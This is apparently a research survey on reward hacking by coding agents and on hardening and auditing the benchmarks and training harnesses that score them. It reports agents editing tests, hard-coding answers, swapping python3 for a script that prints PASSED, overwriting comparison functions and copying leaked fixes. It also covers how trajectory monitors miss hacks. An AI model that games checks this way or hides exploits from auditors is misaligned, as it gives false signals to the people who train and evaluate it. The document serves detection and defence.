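The researchers corrected this after the run. They showed the fixer some honest solutions that had failed, had it relax two defences, and applied the same change to the earlier versions. The final verifier then accepted 98% of Gemini's honest submissions and 92% of Opus's, and still rejected every attack. The published fall in attack success from 62% to 0% is for this corrected version. On the fifth-round verifier, the same change raised the success of documented attacks from 5% to 41%, because most of that verifier's apparent strength had come from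 rejecting honest work along with attacks. A fall in attack success therefore means little unless the repairer also reports the honest pass rate.

### Moving the grader first

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues, including most of the researchers behind the first loop, published a revised method. It first separates the grader from the agent. A program runs the reference solution, records which files the solution changes, and from then on copies only those files into a fresh container that holds the verifier. The initial list is broad, and the fixer can narrow it later.

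Each patch then has to pass three checks. A reviewing model rejects patches that weaken a real check or change what the task asks for. A replay runs a collection of known correct solutions, and all of them must pass. Finally, a solver that has seen only the task instruction attempts the task. If its solution passes and can be replayed, it joins the collection.

The aim is weak-to-strong hardening, in which today's weaker models prepare a harness for stronger ones. GPT-5.6 Luna did the repairs on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and three stronger models then attacked them. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as shares of attempts:

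| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Blind attacks | Attacks using documented exploits | Attacks with the verifier's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Grader separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separated, then one repair based on up to 15 attacks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| Separated, then 15 rounds of the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
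| Loop without separation | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Loop without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Most of the reduction in documented exploits came from separation, and the loop barely reduced them without it. The first study had no separation and used exploits that hijack the environment, which probably explains much of its disappointing 39%.

The loop was more useful against attackers who could read the source. In an Astropy task, the hacker disabled a NumPy comparison function that the tests used. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, and the hacker overwrote that one, so the fixer moved the comparisons into the tests themselves. A single repair based on attacks collected beforehand had left the NumPy function in place. Opus 5 later beat that version in all three attempts and the loop's version in none.

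Even so, 63% of informed attacks on the final version succeeded, so the hardened tasks are much safer than the originals only as long as the agent can't read the verifier. Blind attacks on SETA, the collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, still succeeded in 35.1% of attempts, down from 90.1%. With three attempts per task, Opus 5 could hack half of the 155 SETA tasks after hardening. The pass rate for honest work also fell more on SETA, from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

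Removing all three checks lowered the honest pass rate by 20 points and improved security only slightly. Removing one check at a time lowered the pass rate much less. It fell to 87.6% without the replay and didn't fall at all without the fresh solver or the reviewer. The checks presumably overlap, though each can catch something the others miss. In a task about a PyTorch model, for example, one patch passed all 11 replays but omitted from the list a file that a new, equally valid solution needed. The fresh solver failed, and the fixer put the file back on the list.

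The patching experiments with BenchJack also support separating the agent from the tests. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each of their ten benchmarks once. The original exploits stopped working almost everywhere, but when BenchJack attacked again, the hack rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four had better isolation, deterministic scoring and structured output. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where the agent's files and the tests share a container, the new attacks bypassed the patches. Wang and colleagues conclude that code patches can't fix such flaws, which are design choices that need to be undone.

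They then ran three rounds of patching and attack on the four better benchmarks. The hack rate fell below 10% on all of them and to 0% on WebArena and OSWorld. They chose these four because the first patch had worked on them, so other benchmarks would probably do worse. The loop pairs an attacker with a defender but has no solver, so it doesn't check the second condition. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a cycle that would help. After each patch, agents attempt the task again, and the same judges that found the original problem examine the new passes.

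### Tests that only look like repairs

A code-repair task usually needs additional tests, and a language model can write them in seconds. To check how many of these tests work, Rajan had one model write tests meant to fail on a particular exploit and a second model judge whether each test would block it. Rajan then ran the tests on both the exploit and the reference fix.

In one run the model wrote 111 tests, and the reference failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 that gave a clear result. The tests that Rajan examined more closely had ordinary bugs, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Adding any such test to a loose task would have made the task impossible to pass.

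The judge was little help. Over four runs it gave 92 verdicts that a test blocks its exploit. Rajan could check 61 of them by execution, and 31 were right. In 14 cases the reference failed the test, and in the other 16 both the reference and the exploit passed, so the test did not block the exploit. Discarding tests that fail on the reference removes the first kind of error, but in the runs that did so, only 26 of 42 verdicts were right.

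In the run without that filter, the judge labeled seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Eight tasks are too few to estimate a general failure rate, but the errors behind the unconfirmed repairs are common enough in the larger counts that a model's judgment alone is not enough to accept a repair.

Rajan's own scripts had two faults that raised no error. They selected exploits by position from a results file that a later run had overwritten, so in three of the runs, 19 of the 20 exploit texts differed from the confirmed ones. They also applied only the parts of a patch that fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Either fault can make a repair look successful because the tests were not run on the intended exploit.

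The later version of the pipeline keeps a test only if the reference passes it and the wrong patch fails it, with both runs in the task's container. Rajan applied it to the attempts used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, a public coding agent. These attempts had passed their tests, but model reviewers identified 324 wrong fixes among them. The pipeline produced verified tests for 290 of these fixes. For the other 34, no test the model wrote met both conditions.

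This is a large improvement, but "verified" here means only that one wrong patch fails and one correct patch passes. KernelBench's block on `load_inline` would have met the same standard. A further experiment on DeepSWE gives some idea of how the tests perform on other solutions. Rajan wrote tests for 12 wrong patches on eight tasks, then ran them on all 437 passing patches that leaderboard models had submitted for those tasks. The new tests rejected 31 patches, including the 12 known wrong ones and 19 that nobody has reviewed. Someone would have to read those 19 to determine whether the tests caught additional wrong patches or introduced false negatives.

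### What 404 engineer-hours bought

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how people repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three contracted engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks that two model-run audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. Many of the other repairs were made in earlier rounds and a final pass, so the total time was probably higher.

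To avoid rejecting unusual but correct solutions, they had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference, write a solution from the revised instruction alone. They added the revision to the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In one task, a program lists the applications installed on a Mac. The tests expected `Sample`, but agents reasonably answered `Sample.app` because the instruction didn't say to remove the extension. The engineers added that requirement, and all five systems in the comparison then solved the task, which none had solved before.

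Rajan nevertheless found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. The record of what the engineers changed goes a long way towards explaining this:

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grader or environment decides the score regardless of the solution | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
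| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Most of the repairs help correct solutions pass. The engineers had a rule against editing tests to fit an instruction, and they added only one assertion and no new tests. They therefore removed a task if they noticed its tests were too loose, and otherwise left it unchanged. One of the two audits compared tests with instructions without running anything. The other ran agents and looked for correct patches that the tests had rejected. Unlike Rajan's attacker, neither audit tried to get a wrong patch accepted.

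Dan and colleagues did close a different route to unearned passes by grading each patch in a clean container. Previously, an agent could replace the `python3` program with a script that prints "PASSED" and receive full marks. Some agents that couldn't download a missing software package wrote a fake one, and their work passed in their own container but failed in the clean one.

The revision of Terminal-Bench had a similar emphasis. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some tasks had more than one defect: in 57% of the repaired tasks the instructions and tests did not match, in 43% outside software or websites had changed, and 29% had too little time or memory or another problem with the environment. In one task, the agent had to speed up a database query, and the verifier failed any solution that altered even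 one byte of the database file. Version 2.1 added this condition to the instruction, which had not mentioned it.

The workflow uses models to find defects, reruns the reference solution and leaves every decision to the maintainers. Several repairs that people had proposed treated only the symptom, for example by loosening a text pattern until the complaint went away, which risks letting wrong answers through. Measured against the final set of repairs, the models' flags had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%, so more than two in five flags led to no repair and the models missed eight of the 28 repaired tasks. The workflow helped choose those repairs, so an independent test might give lower figures.

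Honest work passed much more often after the repairs where the tests had been at fault. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%, which accounts for most of the change among the repaired tasks.

### When to drop a task

Discarding a doubtful task is quick and can't introduce new errors, but it can remove hard tasks, which training runs are short of. Of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, 19 were hard.

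Dan and colleagues repaired a task if its instruction was at fault and dropped it if the fix required changing its tests, since a new test changes what the benchmark measures. They also dropped tasks whose tests depended on how the reference solution was written, because stating that requirement would have given away the solution. These rules are sensible for a benchmark, but a training set has no old scores to stay comparable with, so there is less reason to drop a task just because its tests are loose. Rajan's pipeline produced a verified test for each of the 23 hackable tasks in the V2 sample. An auditor could add these tests, then check them against several independent correct solutions.

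A flaw that affects hundreds of tasks should be repaired in the shared harness. The first step is to move the grader to its own container, because any test written for the old arrangement may be easy to bypass. A change to shared code can alter the verdict on every task, so the auditor has to rerun the known exploits and a varied set of correct solutions across the whole collection.

The remaining tasks are those like the `shred` exercise, where the container lacks the evidence for a correct verdict, and those for which repeated attempts produce no test that meets both conditions. An automated repair is cheap enough to try before giving up on a task. Rajan's repair runs on 11 tasks cost less than $6 each in API calls, though they fixed only one or two tasks. If nothing works, the auditor should remove the task, even if that means buying a replacement, because the harness would otherwise keep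 rewarding a known exploit.

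## Spot audits of trajectories

A spot audit is a close examination of a sample of trajectories by people, models or additional tests. The code alone doesn't show whether a fix for `days_in_month` was copied, but the trajectory of a copied fix contains the command that opened the later commit. Spot audits can also reveal exploits that the model found but nobody thought to try when attacking the harness.

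Trajectories also show behavior that the final submission doesn't. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. In one trajectory, Gemini changed the test script before running the tests for the last time, although the solution it submitted was correct. Claude sometimes hard-coded the answers to a few tests, failed the others, and then tried to solve the problem honestly. An auditor who reads only passing attempts will miss failed cheating like Claude's, which earns no reward yet but might later.

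An agent may also abandon honest work because the tests reject it. Nine of the EvilGenie problems were ambiguous, meaning the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs or contradicted the problem statement. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded test answers on four of these nine problems, but on only one of the other 145. Several hacks on the same task can therefore indicate that its tests are too strict.

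### From a sample to a fault in the harness

An audit of this kind has four steps:

1. *Draw the sample.* The auditor draws passing attempts at random, preferably one per task, and adds a smaller random sample of failures. She can also pick out suspicious attempts, such as unusually short ones, but has to leave them out of any estimated rate.
2. *Apply a written rubric.* She asks the same questions about every attempt, and writes the questions before she starts reading so that her standard doesn't drift.
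3. *Confirm by execution.* She runs something that would come out differently if her suspicion were wrong.
4. *Trace the finding to the harness.* She identifies the fault that let the attempt pass and searches the other tasks for the same fault.

A rubric for code repair could look like this:

| Question | Evidence in the trajectory | Confirmation | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the answer come from? | A later commit, web page or installed package that contains the fix | Open the same source from a fresh container | Leaked answer |
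| Did the agent change what the grader uses? | Edits to tests, configuration or system programs | Grade the output in a clean container | Shared container |
| Does the code recognise the tests? | Test values or test names in the patch | Change a tested input slightly | Loose tests |
| Is a requirement missing? | A stated requirement with no code behind it | Run a new test that the reference passes | Loose tests |
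| Did the agent abandon honest work? | Repeated failures, then a sudden special case | Grade the abandoned version by hand | Over-strict tests |

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a language model a much longer rubric for auditing coding attempts. The model first builds three copies of the project, one with the agent's patch, one with the reference fix and one with neither. A test that passes on the unrepaired copy provides no evidence that the patch works. The model then splits the instruction into separately testable requirements, typically 15 to 60, and uses a coverage tool to find branches of the new code that no test ran. It also looks for values that appear in both the patch and the tests, for code that checks whether a test is running, and for functions that work only where the tests call them.

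The rubric treats an agent's stated intentions only as supporting evidence. It also downgrades any finding to a note if the auditor can't write a test that demonstrates it. This rule is sensible for wrong code, but no test can demonstrate that a correct fix was copied. The auditor instead has to show that the agent opened the source and that the submitted code matches it.

### How many attempts to read

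Suppose 10% of attempts pass and 20% of the passes are unearned. Then 2% of all attempts are unearned passes, and the probability that 50 random attempts include at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

Only about five of these 50 attempts will have passed, so the other 45 or so can't be unearned passes. If the auditor instead draws 50 attempts from those that passed, the probability of finding at least one unearned pass is 1 − 0.8⁵⁰, or more than 99.99%, and she should expect to find about ten.

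When she finds nothing, the sample still limits how common unearned passes can be. If a share *r* of passes are unearned, *n* random readings all miss them with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no findings in 300 readings, the limit is about 1%, provided that the reader misses nothing. A reader who catches only 60% of unearned passes needs a larger sample, because the share she can detect is 0.6*r*:

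| Unearned share of passes | Readings for a 95% chance of a finding, perfect reader | The same, reader who catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 24 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

These numbers assume independent readings, but attempts at the same task share its leaks and tests. If the 300 attempts come from only 30 tasks, and all attempts at a task tend to be honest or dishonest together, the sample gives little more information than 30 independent readings, and the limit is close to 10%. Drawing one attempt per task is therefore preferable.

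### Correcting for a fallible reader

Readers also raise false alarms, so the share of attempts they flag isn't the share that are unearned. Let *s* be the share of unearned passes that the reader flags and *f* the share of honest passes that she flags by mistake. The overall flagged share *q* and the true share *r* are then related by

$$q = s\,r + f\,(1-r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

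Suppose a model reads 1,000 passing attempts and flags 120 as unearned. On attempts with known labels, it caught 70% of the unearned passes and wrongly flagged 5% of the earned ones. Corrected for these error rates, the estimated share of unearned passes is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or 10.8%. About 75 of the 120 flags are correct and 45 are false alarms, while the model has missed about 32 unearned passes. If it had flagged only 50 attempts, the estimate would be zero, because a 5% false-alarm rate would produce that many flags even if every pass were earned.

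The corrected estimate is accurate only if the two error rates are. If the true false-alarm rate were 3% instead of 5%, the estimate would rise to 13.4%, and at 8% it would drop to 6.5%. The auditor can measure the false-alarm rate by checking the flagged attempts by hand, provided she also counts the honest attempts that the reader didn't flag. The miss rate is harder to measure because she has to find unearned passes that the reader didn't flag.

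### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan spot-audited the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, which consists of 5,016 SWE-smith trajectories whose patches had passed their tests. The model learned by imitating these trajectories rather than by reinforcement learning, but the tests determined which attempts it learned from, much as a reward would.

Rajan compared 3,973 submitted patches with the reference fixes and found 280 matches. Rajan then took one trajectory per task from the rest, in 12 repositories, ran each patch alongside the reference fix, and got a usable result for 873 patches. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the issue describes.

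Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed these 169 patches under a written rubric. It could clear a patch but couldn't add one to the list. It judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873 rewarded patches), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Harmless differences included the order of results and random draws. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did, which is a different fault in the task.

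Claude Sonnet 5.5, which didn't see these verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and called 32 more patches wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both reviewers have to agree and 10.5% if one is enough. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. All the reviewers were models, and Rajan had no human labels to check them against. The 95% interval of 5.4 to 8.7% covers only sampling error, and switching from one reviewer's standard to the other's moves the estimate by about the width of that interval.

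Some of the patches judged wrong are clear exploits. One detects the random seeds the tests use and returns answers from a table. Another skips one exact path that a test checks. Other patches look like poor work that happened to pass, such as a registry that loads only 400 of 589 lexers (programs that split source code into tokens).

Rajan's audit would not detect copied fixes. Some of the 280 patches that match the reference may have been copied through SWE-smith's git leak, and someone would have to read their trajectories to find out.

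Rajan used similar methods on other sets of passing patches:

| Passing patches | Usable results | Different on a stated case | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith training data | 873 | 169 (19.4%) | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym training data | 485 | 81 (16.7%) | 26 (5.4%) |
| DeepSWE leaderboard | 1,344 | 542 (40.3%) | 12 (0.9%) |

The last row comes from a much stricter review than the others. A patch was flagged only if two models independently judged it wrong. Of the 47 flagged patches, a third review confirmed 12 as wrong, cleared 20 and left 15 undecided. In Open-SWE-Traces, a set of attempts released by Nvidia, Rajan's models judged nine of 384 rewarded patches (2.3%) to be wrong. Two of the nine came from tasks whose tests checked only changes in the maintainers' original update that were unrelated to the issue, so a patch could ignore the issue and still pass.

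Rajan's audit replayed 147 passing leaderboard attempts on Terminal-Bench 2 to reconstruct the state in which each left the machine. Of these, 142 passed again, but four of the 142 had wrong solutions. In one, the agent wrote a program for drawing random samples that failed on skewed distributions, which the verifier didn't test. Rajan had mostly chosen tasks with thin tests, so four in 142 isn't an estimate of the rate of wrong passes across the whole leaderboard.

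### New tests for every passing attempt

Yao and colleagues use a more thorough method. Their auditing model reads each passing patch, lists requirements the patch may violate, and writes a test for each one. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes and the patch fails. A second model then checks each remaining test against the instruction alone, because a patch can also fail a test by departing from an arbitrary choice in the reference solution. A patch is "refuted" if at least one test survives this check.

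They applied this to 4,487 passing attempts by recent models and refuted 1,545, or 34.4%:

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |

The overall rate mainly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the refuted attempts. Without it, the rate is 18.6%. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks.

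One refuted patch was supposed to make the music server Navidrome store the paths of album images. The instruction requires a new database column, but the patch doesn't create one, so the program can't store the paths it collects. The patch passed because the benchmark ran a single test, which only checks that the program finds the image files. The project's own database tests fail on the patch, but the benchmark didn't include them.

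Another patch, for the Open Library website, had to count the notes that the program couldn't move because of a conflict. It always returns 1, and the official test contains exactly one conflict. Although this looks like a deliberate exploit, Yao and colleagues make no claim about the model's intent, because the example in the instruction mentions "one failure". They use other tests to show that the patch is wrong.

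### Why the rates differ so much

On DeepSWE, Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5% of passing attempts, while Rajan confirmed 0.9% as wrong. Part of the gap arises because the two audits used different versions of the benchmark and different sets of attempts, and Rajan left out tasks that the maintainers had already fixed.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the two studies define a wrong patch. Yao and colleagues count a patch as wrong if it has one confirmed violation, whereas Rajan requires three model verdicts to agree that the fix is wrong. Before any model reviewed the patches, Rajan had found that 40.3% behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement, which is close to 43.5%.

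A long instruction also gives an otherwise good patch many chances to fail. If a patch meets each of 30 independent requirements with probability 98%, it meets all of them only 55% of the time. A strict audit would refute the other 45% of such patches even though none was an exploit. The 34.4% is therefore best read as the share of passes with at least one demonstrated fault rather than as a rate of reward hacking.

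Unclear instructions add to the disagreement. One DeepSWE task requires a flag named `is_following_end` on a text window that scrolls as new lines arrive, but the instruction doesn't specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. The reference sets it to false, and all 30 audited attempts set it to true. Yao and colleagues blame the instruction in such cases, and call a requirement ambiguous if the instruction doesn't state it and more than half of the models skip it. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have at least one ambiguous requirement. They concede that models can also share a misreading or neglect a clear requirement that no test rewards.

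Their cost figures imply that the full method costs about $9 per attempt on the three benchmarks where they compared it with a cheaper version, while Rajan's probes of the SWE-smith patches cost about five cents each. The cheaper version writes some tests from the task alone, audits up to three random passing attempts per task, and runs every test it finds on the task's other passing attempts. It caught 72.4% of the attempts that the full audit refuted, at 15.4% of the cost. But the full audit agreed with only about half of its refutations, partly because one test based on a disputed reading of a task can reject every attempt at it. The cheaper version is therefore good for finding weak tests quickly, but it gives a poor estimate of how many passing attempts are wrong.

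### One set of runs, three results

How evaluators treat cheating can matter more than any other choice in an evaluation. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run with the same agent program.

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. R&D World reports that the estimate rises to more than 270 hours if the attempts count as successes. If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

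Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the disputed attempts removes data from some of the most informative tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* adds that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, which makes estimates in that range unstable.

All three estimates use the same runs. Even the 11.3-hour estimate depends on how well METR detects cheating. Any cheating METR missed counts as success and makes the estimate too high, while an honest solution mistaken for cheating would make it too low.

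### How reliable are the readers?

Researchers usually test model readers against human labels, but people can't read everything. Gabor and colleagues had people review 27 submissions, mostly those a model or an automatic check had flagged, and spot-checked some of the rest. They assumed the remaining unflagged submissions were honest, so a hack that every detector missed would count as honest work.

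They found most model judges highly effective on the clear problems, where GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors. This is limited evidence, because the 308 submissions in the comparison contained only 12 hacks by their count, and their reported percentages imply that just four were on clear problems. A judge that misses half of all hacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time. On the nine ambiguous problems, every judge missed two or three hacks, though many of these verdicts were debatable.

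The judges also saw only the problem statement and the final solution file. They could spot hard-coded answers, but they couldn't see where a correct solution came from. Tests that the agents hadn't seen were less useful than the judges, because they failed honest solutions that missed an edge case and passed three of Claude's solutions that relied on a shortcut instead of solving the problem in general.

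Model readers do much worse on TRACE, a test set of whole trajectories. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced the set, which contains 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent. Of these, 268 contain reward hacks, which fall into 54 types. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations and was told to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers checked them.

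The best reader, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one trajectory at a time. This "detection rate" is a macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each of the two labels and averages the results, rather than the share of hacks caught. A reader that labeled all 517 trajectories honest would score about 33%. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks, so an auditor who looked only at the accuracy of its flags would rate it excellent.

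Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the verdicts to learn why models miss hacks. The models often missed a hack because the user in the conversation had accepted the result, or because the agent had openly admitted a shortcoming. They also classified degenerate solutions as ordinary poor engineering. They recognised altered tests more reliably than hacks that depend on context, such as leaked information or misuse of a tool. Correct verdicts usually quoted the offending code and worked out its consequences, and a rubric can require both.

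The reader models scored higher when they compared several trajectories at once. GPT-5.2's score rose to 63%, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 34 percentage points with groups of ten. GRPO already produces groups of attempts at the same task, so an auditor can give the reader a whole group. However, the readers were worse at identifying the type of hack when hacks made up more of the group, so comparison may help least after an exploit has spread through training.

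Using several models as readers may not solve the problem. The three best readers agreed on 90.9% of their verdicts, so a majority vote would often repeat a shared mistake. TRACE's hacks are synthetic, and the hacks a model produces during training might be easier or harder to recognise.

### Planting exploits to measure misses

An auditor can measure which hacks a reader misses if she knows in advance where they are. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes how to embed exploits in a task so that a program can detect with certainty whether the agent used one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to terminal tasks. Both use the method to compare how often models cheat, but an auditor can also check a reader's findings against the program's record.

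For the calendar task, the auditor might leave a file of answers in the container and have the system log every access. If 40 agents use the file and the reader flags 26 of them, her estimate of *s* is 65%. To estimate *f*, she needs attempts that someone has checked by hand, because agents that never touch the file may have cheated in another way.

The 65% applies only to that exploit. A reader who notices an opened answer file may still overlook a special case buried in a long patch, so the auditor should plant several kinds of exploit. She also has to remove them before training, or the model will learn to use them.

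Researchers can also vary what the reader sees. To allow this, Bercovich and colleagues published their hack trajectories with sanitised and stripped versions. Visible reasoning can mislead a reader because a model may exploit a loophole without mentioning it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) addresses this problem.

### The case against waiting for a hack

Wang and colleagues, who built BenchJack, argue that developers shouldn't rely on monitoring after the fact. Such monitoring can detect a flaw only once an agent has exploited it, it costs money on every run, and the detectors are unreliable and easy to fool. They want designers to search for flaws before any agent runs, as BenchJack does.

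The timing objection is strong when auditors read trajectories only after a large training run, because the harness has already rewarded the exploit by then. It is much weaker if they sample attempts from the untrained model or from a short trial run. Even then, an exploit that is rare at that stage may not appear until training has made it more common.

Sampling limits the reading required, because the number of trajectories to read depends on the rate of hacks the auditor wants to rule out, not on the size of the run. The objection that readers are unreliable is harder to dismiss, and TRACE supports Wang and colleagues on this point. Confirming each finding by execution removes many false alarms but doesn't catch the hacks that readers missed.

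BenchJack can miss exploits too, because it looks for kinds of flaw that people had already reported. Searching the harness first takes fewer resources and prevents known exploits from earning any reward. Reading a sample of trajectories afterwards is still worthwhile because a model may have found a kind of exploit that BenchJack doesn't look for.

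## What training does with the gaps that remain

Attackers, model readers and new tests all miss some exploits, so even a repaired harness will reward some incorrect work. Training with that harness may not make incorrect work more common, or may make it more common while the model still improves at the task. In the worst case, the model stops doing the task and cheats elsewhere too. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 have produced each of these outcomes.

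The difference depends largely on whether the verifier's errors are random and independent across attempts, or systematic, like accepting the lookup table for `days_in_month`.

### Errors redrawn at every attempt

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) deliberately corrupted the reward while training Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The tasks came from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of short programming exercises with about three tests each. In the main experiment, they flipped every test result, pass or fail, for a whole group of attempts with probability *p*. They redrew the noise each time a task came up, and scored the trained models with uncorrupted test results.

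Without noise, the model scored 0.890 late in training on 90 validation problems. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the score stayed within one percentage point of that baseline. It was about two points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. However, the confidence intervals are wider than the small differences. At 20% noise, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

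The model can learn from such bad data because inverting a group's rewards exactly reverses its advantages. A lone pass among eight attempts normally has an advantage of +2.47, and in an inverted group it has −2.47. If 20% of groups are inverted, the average is 0.8 × 2.47 − 0.2 × 2.47, or about +1.48. In general, with *A* for the correct advantage and *A′* for the one used in training,

$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-2p)\,A$$

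As long as *p* is below one half, the average update points in the right direction and is only smaller, at least before clipping.

Noise did more damage when it affected individual attempts than when it affected whole groups. The final score was 0.884 without noise. At a noise rate of 10%, inverting whole groups gave a score of 0.883, inverting single attempts gave 0.863, and inverting single test results gave 0.852. The two lowest figures average only two runs each. A likely reason for the difference is that an error in one attempt changes how it ranks against the others in its group.

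Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a condition for learning when a verifier's two error rates differ. It uses Youden's index, *J*, which is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts (the true-positive rate) minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If *w* is the probability that the model answers a task wrongly, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in their simplified model

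$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

As long as the model gives some correct answers and some wrong ones, everything on the right-hand side of the equation except *J* and the minus sign is positive. The share of wrong answers therefore falls toward zero if *J* is positive and rises toward 100% if it is negative. For example, a verifier that accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.3. Training with it takes longer than with a perfect verifier but reaches the same result. In runs on Python tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

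The formula treats all wrong answers alike, which hides the danger of a systematic error. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of those. Another 45% are wrong and always fail, and the last 5% are wrong but use an exploit that always passes. The verifier accepts a tenth of the wrong answers, so *J* is 0.85, which looks excellent. But the exploit always receives a reward of 1, while a correct answer receives 0.95 on average. If training turned all the wrong answers into exploits, *J* would drop to −0.05 without any change to the verifier. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, but in that case a *J* measured beforehand no longer determines the outcome.

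Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled noise doesn't represent persistent blind spots. They also trained with language models as verifiers, whose mistakes are less random. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the verifier kept rising. There was only one run per verifier, but we would expect this pattern if the model had learned to exploit the weaker one.

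### Errors that repeat

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors to an otherwise perfect verifier in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The tasks were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they could always compute the true score alongside the reward. They set the difficulty so that their two main models, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 1.7B, started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with the perfect verifier.

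| Error added to the verifier | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Random false positives (20%) or false negatives (50%) | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
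| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses almost to zero |

False negatives mostly delayed learning because the models could find a way around them. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words, so both could earn rewards for correct sums again. But if the verifier rejects every answer to a certain kind of task, a model can't work around this and learns nothing from those tasks.

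False positives caused lasting harm in two ways. A verifier that accepted answers close to the right one was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all attempts then earned the same reward, which left little to learn from. The "python" error was worse than the "Certainly" error because the models wrote a short program and, since they couldn't run it, made up its output. For the sum above, one answer gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. With "Certainly", the models only put the word in front of mostly correct working.

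Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a pattern *t*, such as a word or phrase:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here *S*ₜ is the set of attempts that contain the pattern, and *A*\* is the advantage a perfect verifier would have given each one. *C* is positive if attempts with the pattern tend to be better than average. In runs that rewarded different three-token phrases, common phrases with a negative *C* led to collapse, while those with a positive *C* usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative *C* tended to disappear before they did damage.

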